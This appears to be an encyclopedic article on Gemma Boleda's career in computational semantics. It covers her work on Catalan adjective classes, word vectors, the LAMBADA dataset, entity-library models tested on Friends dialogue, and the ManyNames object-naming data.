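# Gemma Boleda: a career in computational semantics, from Catalan adjectives to language models

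## Education, posts and the doctoral work on Catalan adjectives

Gemma Boleda is a computational linguist who studies how words convey meaning. She is an ICREA Research Professor in the Department of Translation and Language Sciences at Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) in Barcelona, where she co-leads the research group Computational Linguistics and Linguistic Theory (COLT). ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies, appoints research professors who work at host institutions in Catalonia. It lists her under both surnames, as Boleda Torrent. Computational linguists use computer models and large collections of text, some to build language software and others, like Boleda, mainly to test ideas about language. She describes her aim as understanding better how natural languages convey meaning and why they do it the way they do.

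Boleda came to computing from the humanities. During her degree in Spanish Philology, she worked as a student assistant on a machine translation project in Cologne. She then moved to UPF for a doctorate under Toni Badia. On her second research visit to Saarland University, she met Sabine Schulte im Walde, a specialist in computational semantics, who became her co-supervisor. The dates below come from Boleda's full CV, issued in January 2024.

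| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | B.A. in Spanish Philology | Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona |
| 2001–07 | Doctoral researcher | UPF and Barcelona Media Centre d'Innovació |
| 2003, 2004 | Visiting researcher | Saarland University, Germany |
| 2003 | DEA (pre-doctoral diploma) in Cognitive Science and Language | UPF |
| 2007 | PhD in Cognitive Science and Language | UPF |
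| 2008–11 | Postdoctoral researcher (Juan de la Cierva fellow) | Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) |
| 2010 | Visiting researcher | University of Stuttgart, Germany |
| 2011–12 | Researcher | UPF |
| 2012–15 | Postdoctoral researcher and lecturer (Beatriu de Pinós fellow) | The University of Texas at Austin and UPF |
| 2015–16 | Postdoctoral researcher (Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellow) | University of Trento, Italy |
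| 2017–19 | Tenure-track researcher (Ramón y Cajal fellow) | UPF |
| 2019– | ICREA Research Professor | UPF |

### Meaning from contexts

Boleda started out in formal semantics, which describes the meaning of sentences with logic and set theory. This approach works well for structure, such as how many individuals a sentence is about and what follows from it. It is much less useful for ordinary content words like "run" or "red", whose meanings are vague and shade into one another. In a summary of her career, *Memoria de la trayectoria investigadora y la línea de investigación principal*, Boleda (2015) explained that this was why she also took up distributional semantics, which represents a word's meaning by the contexts where it occurs in large collections of text.

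For example, suppose a program counts how often "cup", "mug" and "piston" occur near "drink", "coffee" and "engine". It gets 40, 30 and 0 for "cup", 30, 40 and 0 for "mug", and 0, 0 and 50 for "piston". Each list of numbers is a word vector. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 0.96 for "cup" and "mug" and 0 for "cup" and "piston". The program gets this result although nobody entered the fact that people drink from cups and mugs. Real vectors are far longer, and on a number of tests they match human judgements, such as that "string" and "cord" are similar but "professor" and "cucumber" are not.

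The vector for "cup" pools information about all the cups that people wrote about. It represents conceptual meaning, which is what the word conveys about cups in general. Someone who complains that "the cup is chipped" has one particular cup in mind, which the vector doesn't identify. Reference is the picking out of particular things or people in a situation, and how it fits together with conceptual meaning became a main subject of Boleda's later research.

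Her doctoral work used contexts too, but mostly grammatical ones. For each adjective, she and her colleagues calculated the proportion of occurrences that had each property of interest. If four in every hundred occurrences of an adjective come with a degree word such as *molt* ("very"), its value for that property is 0.04. They asked whether these proportions are enough to place the adjective in a semantic class, a broad group of words with the same type of meaning.

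### Three classes and their tests

This was difficult to try with adjectives because linguists had no agreed classes for them. Formal semanticists had concentrated on small groups with interesting logical behaviour, and descriptive grammars mixed criteria of form and meaning. WordNet, a widely used lexical database of English, organises adjectives mainly around opposites, which suits "good" and "bad" but not "pulmonary", which has no obvious opposite. Boleda therefore had to develop a classification and test it at the same time.

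The first version of the classification had three classes from the existing literature. Boleda Torrent and Alonso i Alemany tried it out in *Clustering Adjectives for Class Acquisition* (2003). *Modeling Regular Polysemy* (Boleda, Schulte im Walde and Badia, 2012) later set out the grammatical tests in detail.

Qualitative adjectives such as *gran* ("big") name a quality. They accept degree and comparison ("very big", "bigger than"), can follow "is", and in Catalan can stand on either side of the noun. Intensional adjectives such as *presumpte* ("alleged") behave differently, since an alleged murderer may not be a murderer. Most stand only before the noun, they do not readily take degree words, and "Joan is alleged" makes no sense. Relational adjectives such as *pulmonar* ("pulmonary") express a relation to an object, here the lungs. Most come from nouns. They stand directly after the noun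 they modify, so any other adjective after the noun must follow them (*inflamació pulmonar greu*, "serious pulmonary inflammation"), and they do not take "very" either.

Relational adjectives can follow "is" only under narrow conditions. "Tuberculosis can be pulmonary" is fine in Catalan, while "this decision is European" sounds odd. Some linguists had doubted that these words are proper adjectives. In *Relational adjectives as properties of kinds* (2004), Boleda and Louise McNally, a semanticist at UPF, argued that they are, and that they describe kinds of things rather than individual things. On this account, "pulmonary" is a property of kinds of disease, not of one patient's illness. Something is a pulmonary disease if it belongs to a kind that is both a kind of disease and pulmonary. The adjective therefore combines with its noun by intersection, as ordinary adjectives do, but the intersection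 applies to kinds. The account allows the tuberculosis sentence because "tuberculosis" names a kind. By 2015, Boleda counted 119 citations for the paper.

### One word, two classes

Many adjectives pass the tests for more than one class. *Econòmic*, from *economia* ("economy"), is relational in *recuperació econòmica*, where it means "of the economy", and qualitative in *pantalons econòmics*, where it means "cheap". The grammar changes with the sense. Trousers can be *molt econòmics* ("very cheap"), but an economic analysis of data cannot be "very economic". Similarly, *familiar* can describe a family meeting or a familiar face, and *amorós* a love problem or a lovely boy. In each case one sense means roughly "pertaining to" the noun and the other "characteristic of" it. When many words share the same pair of related senses, the pattern is called regular polysemy.

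In 2012 Boleda and colleagues compared two ways for a computer model to represent polysemous adjectives such as *econòmic*. The first gives them classes of their own, so *econòmic* belongs to a "qualitative-relational" class separate from the qualitative and relational classes. The second uses only the basic classes and assigns *econòmic* to both the qualitative and the relational one. With *n* basic classes and at most two senses per word, the first approach needs *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 classes, which is six for three basic classes and 55 for ten. It also allows a combined class to have properties unrelated to those of the classes it combines.

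They tested the separate-class model by clustering, a procedure that groups items with similar numbers without using labels. The data were 3,521 adjectives from about eight million words of Catalan text, in a set-up nearly identical to that of 2003. Four doctoral students had labelled a sample of 101 for comparison. If polysemous adjectives formed a class, they should have ended up together, with values between those of the basic classes, but they did not. When the program made three groups, the eleven qualitative-relational adjectives in the sample split three, five and three. Boleda and colleagues explained this by saying that most adjectives occur predominantly in one of their senses. The program put *irònic* ("ironic"), which was mainly qualitative in these texts, with the qualitative adjectives, and *militar* ("military") with the relational ones.

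The same experiment changed the classification. The random sample contained no purely intensional adjective, so the researchers added two by hand, and both ended up among the qualitative adjectives. The literature they had reviewed mentioned fewer than a dozen in all. A group that small can simply be listed, and they folded it into the qualitative class, although formal semanticists had given it most of their attention. (Boleda returned to "alleged" and its like with word vectors a few years later.)

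The judges' disagreements led to a new class, event-related adjectives. The four judges had disagreed on 17 of the 24 labelled adjectives in one mixed cluster, but on only 10 of 42 in the mainly qualitative cluster. Many of the disputed adjectives came from verbs, like *protector* ("protecting"). The meaning of such an adjective includes an event, so it names neither a simple quality nor a relation to an object. Like relational adjectives, event-related ones usually follow the noun and tend not to take degree words, but they can follow "is", as in *aquest país és exportador* ("this country is exporting"). Adding this class gave the scheme a clearer logic, because its three classes correspond to qualities, objects and events.

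### Word formation against word use

The revised classes were already in use by 2004, though the papers from 2004 to 2009 call qualitative adjectives "basic" and relational ones "object" adjectives. A very simple way to assign adjectives to these classes is to call an adjective relational if it comes from a noun, event-related if it comes from a verb, and qualitative otherwise. This method fails when a word's meaning has moved away from its origin. *Amable*, for example, is literally "suitable to be loved" but now means "kind". Boleda expected the way people use a word in sentences to be the better guide.

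Boleda, Badia and Batlle tested this hypothesis in *Acquisition of Semantic Classes for Adjectives from Distributional Evidence* (2004). They clustered 2,283 adjectives from 16.5 million words of text, using only the parts of speech of the surrounding words, and compared the results with three judges' labels for 80 adjectives. The clusters agreed with the labels for 73% of the words, compared with 65% for the word-formation rule. The difference is about six of the 80 words, so it supports the hypothesis only weakly. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) was 0.56 for the clusters and 0.49 for the rule. Event-related adjectives did not form a group. The cluster that should have held them mostly contained adjectives that take a complement, like "jealous" in "jealous of Mary".

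A year later, word formation and syntactic function gave closer results. In *Morphology vs. Syntax in Adjective Class Acquisition*, Boleda, Badia and Schulte im Walde (2005) trained decision trees, which sort items through a sequence of simple questions, on 186 labelled adjectives. Accuracy was 70.1% with word formation alone, 73.8% with syntactic function alone and only 74.7% with both. Assigning every adjective to the largest class would have given 46.8%.

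Classifying by syntax gave the right class for 32 adjectives that word formation got wrong. Of these, 17 were noun-based adjectives that had become qualitative, the kind of drift Boleda had predicted. For another 30 adjectives, word formation was right and syntax was wrong, and many of these errors were confusions between qualitative and event-related adjectives. Relational adjectives had a clear grammatical profile, following their noun in 94% of occurrences on average, compared with 69% and 68% for the other two classes.

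These trees gave each word a single class. Polysemy was left for later because the judges had low agreement on a word's second class, with a kappa of 0.21, compared with 0.74 for its main class. They also disagreed about which words were polysemous.

### Asking native speakers

For the next round, the group drew 210 adjectives, balanced for frequency, derivation and suffix, from a hand-coded database by Roser Sanromà. *An Analysis of Human Judgements on Semantic Classification of Catalan Adjectives* (Boleda, Schulte im Walde and Badia, 2009) describes the web experiment, in which members of the public completed a definition instead of choosing a label. For *bèl·lic* ("of war"), a participant might pick "related to ___" and write "war", which counts as a relational answer. Participants could complete other patterns with a synonym or opposite (qualitative) or with a verb (event-related), and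 could fill in two patterns if they felt the word had two senses. Of the 603 people who took part, 322 gave usable answers, each for a set of 30 adjectives.

Agreement among participants was poor, with kappa between 0.20 and 0.34; the 2012 article gives 0.31 to 0.45 for the same experiment. Both ranges are too low for a reliable set of labels. Polysemous and event-related adjectives were the most difficult. Some of this difficulty may come from the format, since participants had no example sentences and almost no instructions, but trained judges had also struggled with these two groups.

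In the end, three experts settled the labels by discussion, using the participants' answers and corpus examples. They judged 107 adjectives purely qualitative, 37 event-related and 30 relational, and assigned each of the remaining 36 (about 17%) to two classes. Because they decided by consensus, there is no measure of how far three other experts would have agreed with them.

### The 84% and the 69.1%

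Boleda's thesis, *Automatic acquisition of semantic classes for adjectives*, dates from 2007. Boleda, Schulte im Walde and Badia tested the second model of polysemy in *Modelling Polysemy in Adjective Classes by Multi-Label Classification* (2007). They replaced the single choice of a class with three yes-or-no decisions about whether an adjective is qualitative, whether it is event-related and whether it is relational. An adjective with two positive answers is polysemous. The best single classifier gave the exact label for 62.5% of the adjectives (62.3% in the detailed results). Accuracy rose to 84% when six classifiers voted, each using its own kind of evidence, such as suffixes, syntactic function or neighbouring parts of speech.

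The best result in the 2012 journal article, which the same three researchers first submitted in December 2008, is 69.1%. The 210 adjectives and the 51% baseline for calling every word qualitative are the same as in 2007, but the voting method is different. In 2012 a hundred decision trees voted, each trained on a random third of the features, whereas in 2007 there was one classifier for each kind of linguistic evidence. The two percentages therefore come from different systems and do not show how a single system changed over time.

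That does not explain why the later system did so much worse. In a footnote, Boleda and colleagues report that they also tried grouping the features by linguistic type, essentially the 2007 idea. This beat the best single classifier (62.5%) but not the random subsets, so a design close to the earlier one did no better than 69.1% in the 2012 experiments. They do not mention the 84%. The earlier result was also surprising. Four classifiers that were each right on 52% to 53.5% of the words reached 81.5% by voting, which requires that they seldom made the same mistakes, although all four drew on much the same grammatical contexts. It seems safer to take 69.1% as the outcome of this work.

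Boleda and colleagues considered that figure about as good as the task allowed, because human agreement was an estimated 68%. That estimate is only a rough upper limit, because it measures how often the web participants matched the experts' labels and is weak evidence of how well experts would match each other. Still, their practical conclusion that better results would require clearer classes before better algorithms holds up.

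That matters most for the event-related class. Word formation alone was enough to classify 89.1% of adjectives correctly as event-related or not, and combining it with other evidence did not noticeably improve accuracy. Only two of the 18 features the researchers designed to capture grammatical behaviour separated event-related from qualitative adjectives. The case for the class therefore rests much more on where the words come from and what linguists take them to mean than on how Catalan writers use them.

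The 2012 article favours treating a polysemous adjective as a member of several classes over creating separate classes for polysemous adjectives. The theoretical argument is good, but the experiments did not compare the two models directly. The separate-class model was tested using unlabelled clustering and the old classification, while the multiple-class model was tested using labelled training data and the new one, a choice the researchers called technically sub-optimal. The multiple-class model also finds too much polysemy. In one run it assigned two classes to 26 adjectives that the experts had placed in one, and one class to 13 that the experts had placed in two. Part of the reason is that it decides on each of the three classes independently. If being qualitative and being event-related were unrelated, about 19 of the 210 adjectives would be expected to be both. The classifier found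 19, while the experts had found 7. Boleda and colleagues planned to work next on models that treat each occurrence of a word separately, in its context.

### Text collections for Catalan

In the research plan for her fellowship at UPC, *Memoria de la actividad de investigación a realizar por el investigador candidato*, Boleda proposed to extend these methods to verbs and nouns, and to Spanish. This work needs a lot of text, and she had already helped to collect some. In 2006, she and five colleagues presented CUCWeb, a corpus of Catalan from the web. Wikicorpus followed in 2010. It contains Wikipedia text in Catalan, Spanish and English, automatically labelled with word senses. Boleda built it with Samuel Reese, a master's student she mentored at UPC, and three other researchers.

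## Testing semantic theory with word vectors in Austin and Trento

In 2011 Boleda returned to UPF for ten months to work on Louise McNally's project to develop a distributional model of phrase meaning. Until then she had mostly sorted single Catalan words into classes by the contexts they appear in. Over the next six years she used word vectors, mainly for English, to test semanticists' claims about phrases and names.

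Two fellowships paid for most of this work. The Beatriu de Pinós fellowship, from the Catalan government with European co-funding, covered 26 months in the Department of Linguistics at The University of Texas at Austin and then a year back at UPF. Boleda's mentor in Austin was the computational linguist Katrin Erk. Boleda also joined a project on inference from text that Erk ran with Raymond Mooney, head of the university's Artificial Intelligence Lab. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the project with $1.3 million.

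In June 2015 she moved to CIMeC, the Center for Mind/Brain Sciences at the University of Trento, on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship from the European Union. It provided €180,277 for a project called LOVe, "Linking Objects to Vectors in distributional semantics". According to her CV, she turned down €170,000 from the Spanish government for a project of the same name at UPF. She returned to UPF in 2017 with the larger AMORE grant to continue the work.

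By the time she reached Trento, she had known her main collaborators for years. She had published with McNally and with Sebastian Padó since 2004, and had worked with Padó's group in Stuttgart in 2010. She began working with Marco Baroni, at CIMeC, in 2011, and their first joint paper, in 2012, added information from images to word vectors.

### How to compute a phrase

People understand phrases they have never heard or read, so a theory of meaning has to explain how the meanings of words combine. The simplest ways to combine word vectors are to add or multiply them. Boleda, Vecchi and colleagues (2012) illustrated this with "white dress" in *First-order vs. higher-order modification in distributional semantics*.

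Suppose a program counts how often each word occurs near "wedding" and "funeral". It gets 6 and 1 for "white", and 5 and 4 for "dress". Adding these vectors gives (11, 5) for "white dress", and multiplying them number by number gives (30, 4). Both results lean towards weddings more than "dress" does on its own, as they should.

Another method, which Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed in 2010, treats the adjective as a function that turns a noun's vector into a phrase's vector. The function is a matrix, or table of weights. For "white", the weights might be:

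- new "wedding" value = 2 × old "wedding" value + 0 × old "funeral" value
- new "funeral" value = 0.1 × old "wedding" value + 0.5 × old "funeral" value

Applying this to "dress" gives (10, 2.5). The method is more flexible because each adjective has its own matrix and each new number can depend on all the old ones.

Researchers set the weights using phrases that are frequent enough to have vectors of their own. The program treats "white dress" as one word and counts its contexts directly. In the toy example, this observed vector is (9, 3). Researchers choose the weights that bring computed vectors as close as possible to observed ones, then check the cosine between the two on other phrases. In the toy example, the cosine with the observed vector is 0.99 for the sum but already 0.94 for "dress" alone, so a method is worth using only if it comes closer than the noun alone.

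### Former bassists and alleged murderers

Formal semanticists classify adjectives by the inferences they allow. A white dress is both white and a dress, so the phrase describes the overlap between the set of white things and the set of dresses. White wine is wine, but its colour is closer to yellow. A former bassist is no longer a bassist, and nobody can simply be "former". Semanticists therefore analyse intensional adjectives such as "former" and "alleged" as higher-order modifiers, which apply to the meaning of the noun rather than directly to a person.

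Adding or multiplying vectors mixes the features of the adjective with those of the noun, which might be good enough for "white". But it is hard to see what features all alleged things have in common. Matrices, which work much like the functions of formal semantics, should therefore have an advantage with intensional adjectives.

The 2012 study used 2.8 billion words of English to compare 369 phrases containing colour words with 1,200 containing one of ten intensional adjectives. "Alleged" was too rare to include. In the observed vectors, phrases like "white towel" were closest to their adjective, phrases like "white wine" were further from it, and phrases like "former bassist" were much further still. Every composition method also did worse on the intensional phrases than on the literal colour phrases. Boleda and colleagues took this as evidence that the type of modification is reflected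 in how people use phrases.

The earlier finding did not hold up. In *Intensionality was only alleged* (2013), Boleda, Baroni and colleagues pointed out two problems with the earlier study: colour words are a very narrow comparison group, and the researchers had not separated the test phrases from the training phrases. They then paired 16 intensional adjectives, now including "alleged", with 16 ordinary ones of similar frequency, such as "wide", "naive" and "ripe", and held back 50 test phrases per adjective, 1,600 in all. The table gives the average cosine between computed and observed vectors.

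| Method | Intensional adjectives | Ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix per adjective | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two matrices shared by all phrases, then addition | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Weighted addition | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Dilation (stretching the noun's vector towards the adjective's) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Noun alone | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Multiplication | 0.32 | 0.32 |

No method performed worse on the intensional adjectives than on the others. The contrast in the observed vectors also disappeared, and it did not reappear in a preliminary study that paired phrases with the same noun, such as "former bassist" and "male bassist".

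Two other factors did matter, whatever the type of adjective. One was how many senses the noun has. In "ripe shock", the noun has a rare sense, a pile of sheaves of grain, so the phrase is far from the noun's usual contexts. The other was whether the adjective names a typical attribute. "Former" is typical of a mayor but not of a retreat, and "former mayor" is closer to both of its words than "former retreat" is. The measure of typicality was rough because it relied on how strongly the two words are associated in text, so "black hole" scores high although black is not a typical colour for holes.

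Boleda and colleagues concluded that adjectives in general, including "white", work as functions on noun meanings. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the two types of adjective behave alike. Each adjective's matrix had 350 × 350 (122,500) weights, while weighted addition had two for the whole language. A method with so many more weights could well perform better even if semanticists were wrong about higher-order meaning. Finding no difference between the types also doesn't make "alleged" equivalent to "white". The researchers accepted that counts of neighbouring words, or cosines between them, may miss the differences.

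Composition was useful for rare phrases, however. In a small pilot, one linguist compared the nearest neighbours of computed and observed vectors without knowing which was which. The linguist preferred the observed ones for frequent phrases (60% of the time) and the computed ones for rare phrases (59%). For "nasty cough", the matrix method gave "nasty cold" as a neighbour, while the observed vector gave "medical attention".

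### From concepts to particular things

Boleda wanted to combine word vectors with logic, not replace it. In her career summary, she set herself the goal of integrating formal and distributional semantics, which have complementary strengths. Other researchers were also trying to do this, under the name of formal distributional semantics. Boleda organised a workshop on it with Aurélie Herbelot and Zamparelli in 2013, and edited a special issue of the journal *Computational Linguistics* with Herbelot in 2016.

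The combination is awkward because similarity between vectors does not reliably show what is true. "White man" and "black man" have very similar vectors, but a white man is not a black man. Erk, Mooney and their colleagues had to replace the word vectors in one inference system with a symbolic source. Facts about particular things raise the same problem. Vectors can represent Italy as more like Spain than like Germany, but it is not obvious how they would represent its population.

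Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) looked for such facts in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*. They took ready-made vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities, computed from 100 billion words of news, and matched them with entries in Freebase, a public database. Each country had up to 707 numerical attributes, such as fertility rate in a given year, and 247 yes-or-no ones, such as membership of the World Bank. For each attribute, they trained a simple statistical model (logistic regression) on some of the countries, then applied it to other countries.

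On yes-or-no attributes of countries, the predictions were right 90% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 86%, and a model given the Freebase facts as input scored 96%. The gain is clearer in the F-score, which rose from 0.13 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives no credit for correct "no" answers. On numeric attributes, a country's predicted rank was off by an average of 22% of the length of the list, compared with 35% for guessing the mean and 14% for the model given the facts.

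The information in the vectors depends on what people write about. Income per person was easier to predict than total income, presumably because writers describe countries as rich or poor but seldom discuss the size of their economies in ways that affect word choice. Telephone codes were easy to predict because they follow geography (codes starting with 2 are mostly African). Prediction failed for the numerical country codes of the ISO standard, which are roughly alphabetical. Predictions were best for location. Distances between cities computed from the predicted coordinates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real distances, against 0.45 for the raw vectors. Some errors looked cultural, such as placing the Pacific island of Nauru in the Indian Ocean, near better-known holiday islands.

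However, "encode" overstates the numerical results. The score uses ranks, so in the researchers' own illustration, a prediction of 56 million people for Spain counts as correct as long as Spain still comes between Germany and the Netherlands. The method recovers roughly where a country ranks by population, not the population itself.

A more basic kind of knowledge is what sort of thing a name stands for. In *Instances and Concepts in Distributional Space*, Boleda, Gupta and Padó (2017) compared the relation between an instance and its concept, such as Mozart and "composer", with the relation between a concept and a broader one, such as "chemist" and "scientist". They took 7,106 pairs of the first kind and 7,622 of the second from WordNet. They mixed each set with three times as many wrong pairs, such as "Mozart – garden" and the reversed "composer – Mozart", and trained a classifier to identify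 the correct pairs.

The F-score was 0.79 for instances and 0.31 for concepts. Boleda and colleagues attributed the gap to the deep difference between individuals and classes, which the vectors seem to reflect. Names were more similar to their nearest neighbours (average cosine 0.53) than concepts were to theirs (0.39). But some of the gap probably comes from the data. The instance pairs involve 540 concepts, with about 13 pairs each, while the concept pairs involve 2,369 broader concepts, with about three pairs each, so the classifier had many more examples of composers than of most broader categories. Part of the instance task was also trivial, since a rule based only on capital letters spotted every reversed pair.

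The classifier's errors show how general associations can be mistaken for facts. It labeled Franz Kafka a statesman, probably because people discuss his novels in connection with bureaucracy. It also accepted the pair "Einstein – river", apparently because Albert Einstein's son was an expert on sediment.

All these experiments used famous names, which appear in enough text to build a vector from. Having plenty of text doesn't help with "my neighbour" or "the bird we saw this morning", because the same words refer to different individuals on different occasions. The 2017 paper describes distributional representations as "notoriously bad at handling discrete knowledge", and Boleda returned to the relation between discrete and continuous descriptions of language in a 2025 position paper.

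### The LAMBADA dataset

LOVe also helped fund a test of whether language models, which predict the next word of a text, can follow a story. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), a group from Trento and Amsterdam that included Boleda and Baroni, presented it in *The LAMBADA dataset*. Each item is a passage of about 75 words from an unpublished novel with the last word missing. In one passage, a woman explains to a man with a cigarette how to press the shutter. In the final sentence, he throws the cigarette away and takes "the ___". That sentence alone could end in almost anything, but the earlier sentences make it clear that the missing word is "camera".

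To make sure every item had this property, the researchers first removed passages where any of four simple language models gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Then they paid people online to guess the word. Two people in a row had to guess it exactly after reading the whole passage. Up to ten others then saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each, and if any of them found the word, the researchers rejected the passage. About one passage in 25 survived the human stages, which left 10,022 passages at an average cost of $1.24 each.

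In more than 80% of the items the missing word, or another form of it, occurs earlier in the passage, and nearly half of the missing words are names. Readers therefore often had to work out which person or thing was being mentioned again. Other items need more inference. In one, the narrator eats a breakfast of toast and fruit and regrets the lack of coffee. The missing word is "coffee", which does not occur earlier in the passage.

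The best language model tested in 2016 scored 0.1% on LAMBADA, while picking a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%. The same models did reasonably well on unfiltered passages from the same novels, where the best reached 21.9%. Paperno and colleagues acknowledged that standard models were bound to fail on LAMBADA, since the first filter had removed the passages that similar models could solve. The near-zero scores therefore understate how well those models could use context, although people could still solve every item.

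They also suggested that attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at particular earlier words, might improve the results. Models built around attention did far better within a few years. OpenAI reported 63% accuracy on LAMBADA for GPT-2 in 2019, and 86% in 2020 for GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt. LAMBADA is no longer much use for measuring the limits of language models.

### Boleda's assessment

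Boleda reviewed the field in *Distributional Semantics and Linguistic Theory*, which she posted in 2019 and published in the *Annual Review of Linguistics* in 2020. She argued that word vectors are useful to linguists because they describe a word along many dimensions, allow for degrees, and come from data rather than a linguist's intuitions. Her evidence came from studies of how meanings change over time, words with several senses, and how grammar and meaning interact. But she judged that the approach had made only a limited impact on theoretical linguistics so far.

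Boleda acknowledged the method's weaknesses. It can produce spurious effects, which come from the data or the technique and not from the language. The contrast between colour words and intensional adjectives that she reported in 2012 and withdrew in 2013 is arguably an example. Research has also concentrated heavily on English, partly because vectors need so much text. Her experiments on phrases used 2.8 billion words, about 170 times the 16.5 million words of Catalan in her 2004 study of adjectives.

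## Studying reference and naming at Pompeu Fabra

Boleda returned to UPF in 2017 as a tenure-track researcher, two years before her ICREA appointment. She brought a €1.5 million Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC). According to her CV, 11% of applicants in that competition succeeded (8% of women). The grant, number 715154, ran until January 2023 and paid for AMORE, "A distributional MOdel of Reference to Entities". Her work in Trento had shown that vectors for famous names contain some facts about the people or things named. AMORE was meant to handle any person or thing that comes up in conversation, including those without a name.

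### Connecting words to things

Boleda still wanted to combine the strengths of word vectors and formal semantics. Word vectors can show that "box" and "package" have similar meanings, while formal semantics can represent that "it" refers to the box in "The man lifted a box. It was heavy". In her grant proposal, *A distributional MOdel of Reference to Entities* (Boleda, 2016), she set out to build one model that could do both. To show the limits of logic on its own, she cited a 2005 system that judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered yes, it was right 77% of the time, but it found only 6% of the true cases, partly because it could not connect a vehicle hitting a parked truck with "car accident".

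Boleda's solution was a neural network with an "entity library", a memory holding a separate vector for each person or thing. Given "Bob is a Law student, but Ann studies Medicine", the network should create one vector for Bob and one for Ann, and add each person's field of study to their vector. To interpret "the Medicine student", it would compare the phrase with every vector and answer "Ann". The design followed a theory by the formal semanticist Hans Kamp, who had deliberately left general knowledge about the world out of it. Boleda planned to use word vectors to supply that knowledge.

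Later experiments added pictures. If the model was shown a plant, a white cat, a black dog, a black cat and a white dog, one at a time, it should accept "the white cat" but reject "the white animal", because two of the animals were white.

### The research group

COLT dates from the same period. Boleda's CV lists Catalan government funding for the group from 2017, with her as principal investigator. The group held a kick-off workshop to introduce itself to local researchers, and Baroni, Boleda's collaborator from Trento, gave the keynote. Baroni joined UPF in 2019, also as an ICREA research professor, according to ICREA's *Marco Baroni*.

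In her ICREA report for 2021, Boleda wrote that she headed COLT. Since the report for 2022, she has written that she co-leads it. The group's Bluesky account, Computational Linguistics @UPF (2025), lists Boleda, Baroni, Thomas Brochhagen and Iria de Dios Flores.

UPF's *People* page lists where earlier members went. Carina Silberer left in 2020 for an assistant professorship at the University of Stuttgart, and Matthijs Westera for one at Leiden. Laura Aina and Ionut-Teodor Sorodoc were doctoral students until 2022 and became researchers at Amazon. These four and Boleda built the first version of the entity library.

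### Characters in *Friends*

They tried it out at SemEval-2018, a competition in which teams test their systems on the same data. Task 4 used dialogue from the first two seasons of the television series *Friends*. In one line, Joey tells Ross, "I think you love her". The system has to link "I" to Joey, "you" to Ross and "her" to the right woman. It gets the words and the speakers' names, but no pictures and no description of the characters.

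*AMORE-UPF at SemEval-2018 Task 4* (Aina, Silberer and colleagues, 2018) combines a standard network for processing text with a library of one vector per character. For each mention of a person, the network computes a vector, compares it by cosine similarity with every vector in the library and chooses the character whose vector is closest. The library changes only during training.

The system came first of four on the main measure, the average of each character's F-score, which counts a minor character as much as Ross. A year later, in *What do Entity-Centric Models Learn?*, Aina, Silberer and colleagues (2019) tested an improved version and a second model that can also update its library during a scene. The table gives the F-scores out of 100.

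| System | All characters | Main characters |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, no library | 26.4 | 79.5 |
| 2018, fixed library | 41.1 | 79.4 |
| 2019, no library | 34.4 | 85.0 |
| 2019, fixed library | 49.6 | 84.9 |
| 2019, library with updates | 52.5 | 84.8 |

The library helped with the rare characters, which are difficult for neural networks because there are few examples to learn from. It made no difference for the main characters.

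The 2019 analysis showed that the models had not learned who the characters are, despite their better scores. Much of the improvement came from the word "I" and its forms, which make up 44% of the mentions. The improved models use the same vector for a character as speaker and as the person mentioned, so they can learn once that "I" means whoever is speaking and apply this to someone with only a few lines. Without a library, the network has to learn it again for each character. Some of the gain also came from the extra processing step, since versions with an ordinary layer in place of the cosine comparison did almost as well. The updates contributed nothing, and switching them off during testing did not lower the score.

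Aina and colleagues then tested the models' knowledge directly. They took facts from a *Friends* fan site and wrote 231 descriptions that each fit one character, such as "This person is the brother of Monica Geller". The fixed library led to the right character 2.2% of the time and the updated one 1.3%, while guessing would have scored 1.5%. On gender, which a model needs for "he" and "she", the scores were 55% and 61%, against 50% for guessing. (The paper describes the gender scores as a measure based on ranks, but a 50% baseline only makes sense for plain accuracy.)

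The training data had not included sentences like these, so the unfamiliar format could explain part of the failure. But the gender test compared the vectors directly, without full sentences, and still found very little. The "entity library" had improved the score without becoming a store of knowledge about entities. Aina and colleagues still found the original idea plausible, but concluded that these models gave it no convincing support.

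In AMORE's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, Boleda acknowledged that the team had not managed to design a model that was significantly better at reference. During the project, the computing power needed for the best models had grown beyond what universities could afford, so the team turned to analysing existing models. She judged that these models, including ChatGPT, were excellent at conceptual meaning but severely lacking in reference. That was in early 2023, and language models have improved enormously since.

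### What people call things

The team had more success studying how people refer to things. Someone who sees a chihuahua across a park might call it a "chihuahua", a "dog" or something else, and Boleda wanted to know what the choice depends on. Earlier research had mostly used drawings of textbook examples, which hide much of the variation.

In *Object Naming in Language and Vision* (2020), Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda introduced ManyNames, a dataset of 25,000 objects in everyday photographs with 36 names for each. A red box marked the object, and participants typed the first name that came to mind. People sometimes disagreed about which object the box marked, since a box around a coat, for instance, may also contain the person wearing it. In *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming* (2020), Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues therefore released a second version with verified names. The English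 data now have an average of about 31 names per object. ManyNames also has a Mandarin version, with about 20 names for each of 1,319 objects, and a smaller Catalan set.

The researchers measure variation with entropy, written H. H is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the names, where *p* is the share of people who chose a given name. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people split evenly between two names.

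Two photographs in ManyNames each show a woman whom some people called a "tennis player". For the first, 17 people wrote "woman", 8 "tennis player", 4 "player" and 2 "athlete". The shares are 0.55, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.06, which contribute 0.48, 0.50, 0.38 and 0.26 to the sum, so H is 1.62. For the second, 30 people wrote "woman", 3 "tennis player" and 2 "girl", and H is 0.73. "Woman" is the most common name for both, but people agreed on it far more for the second.

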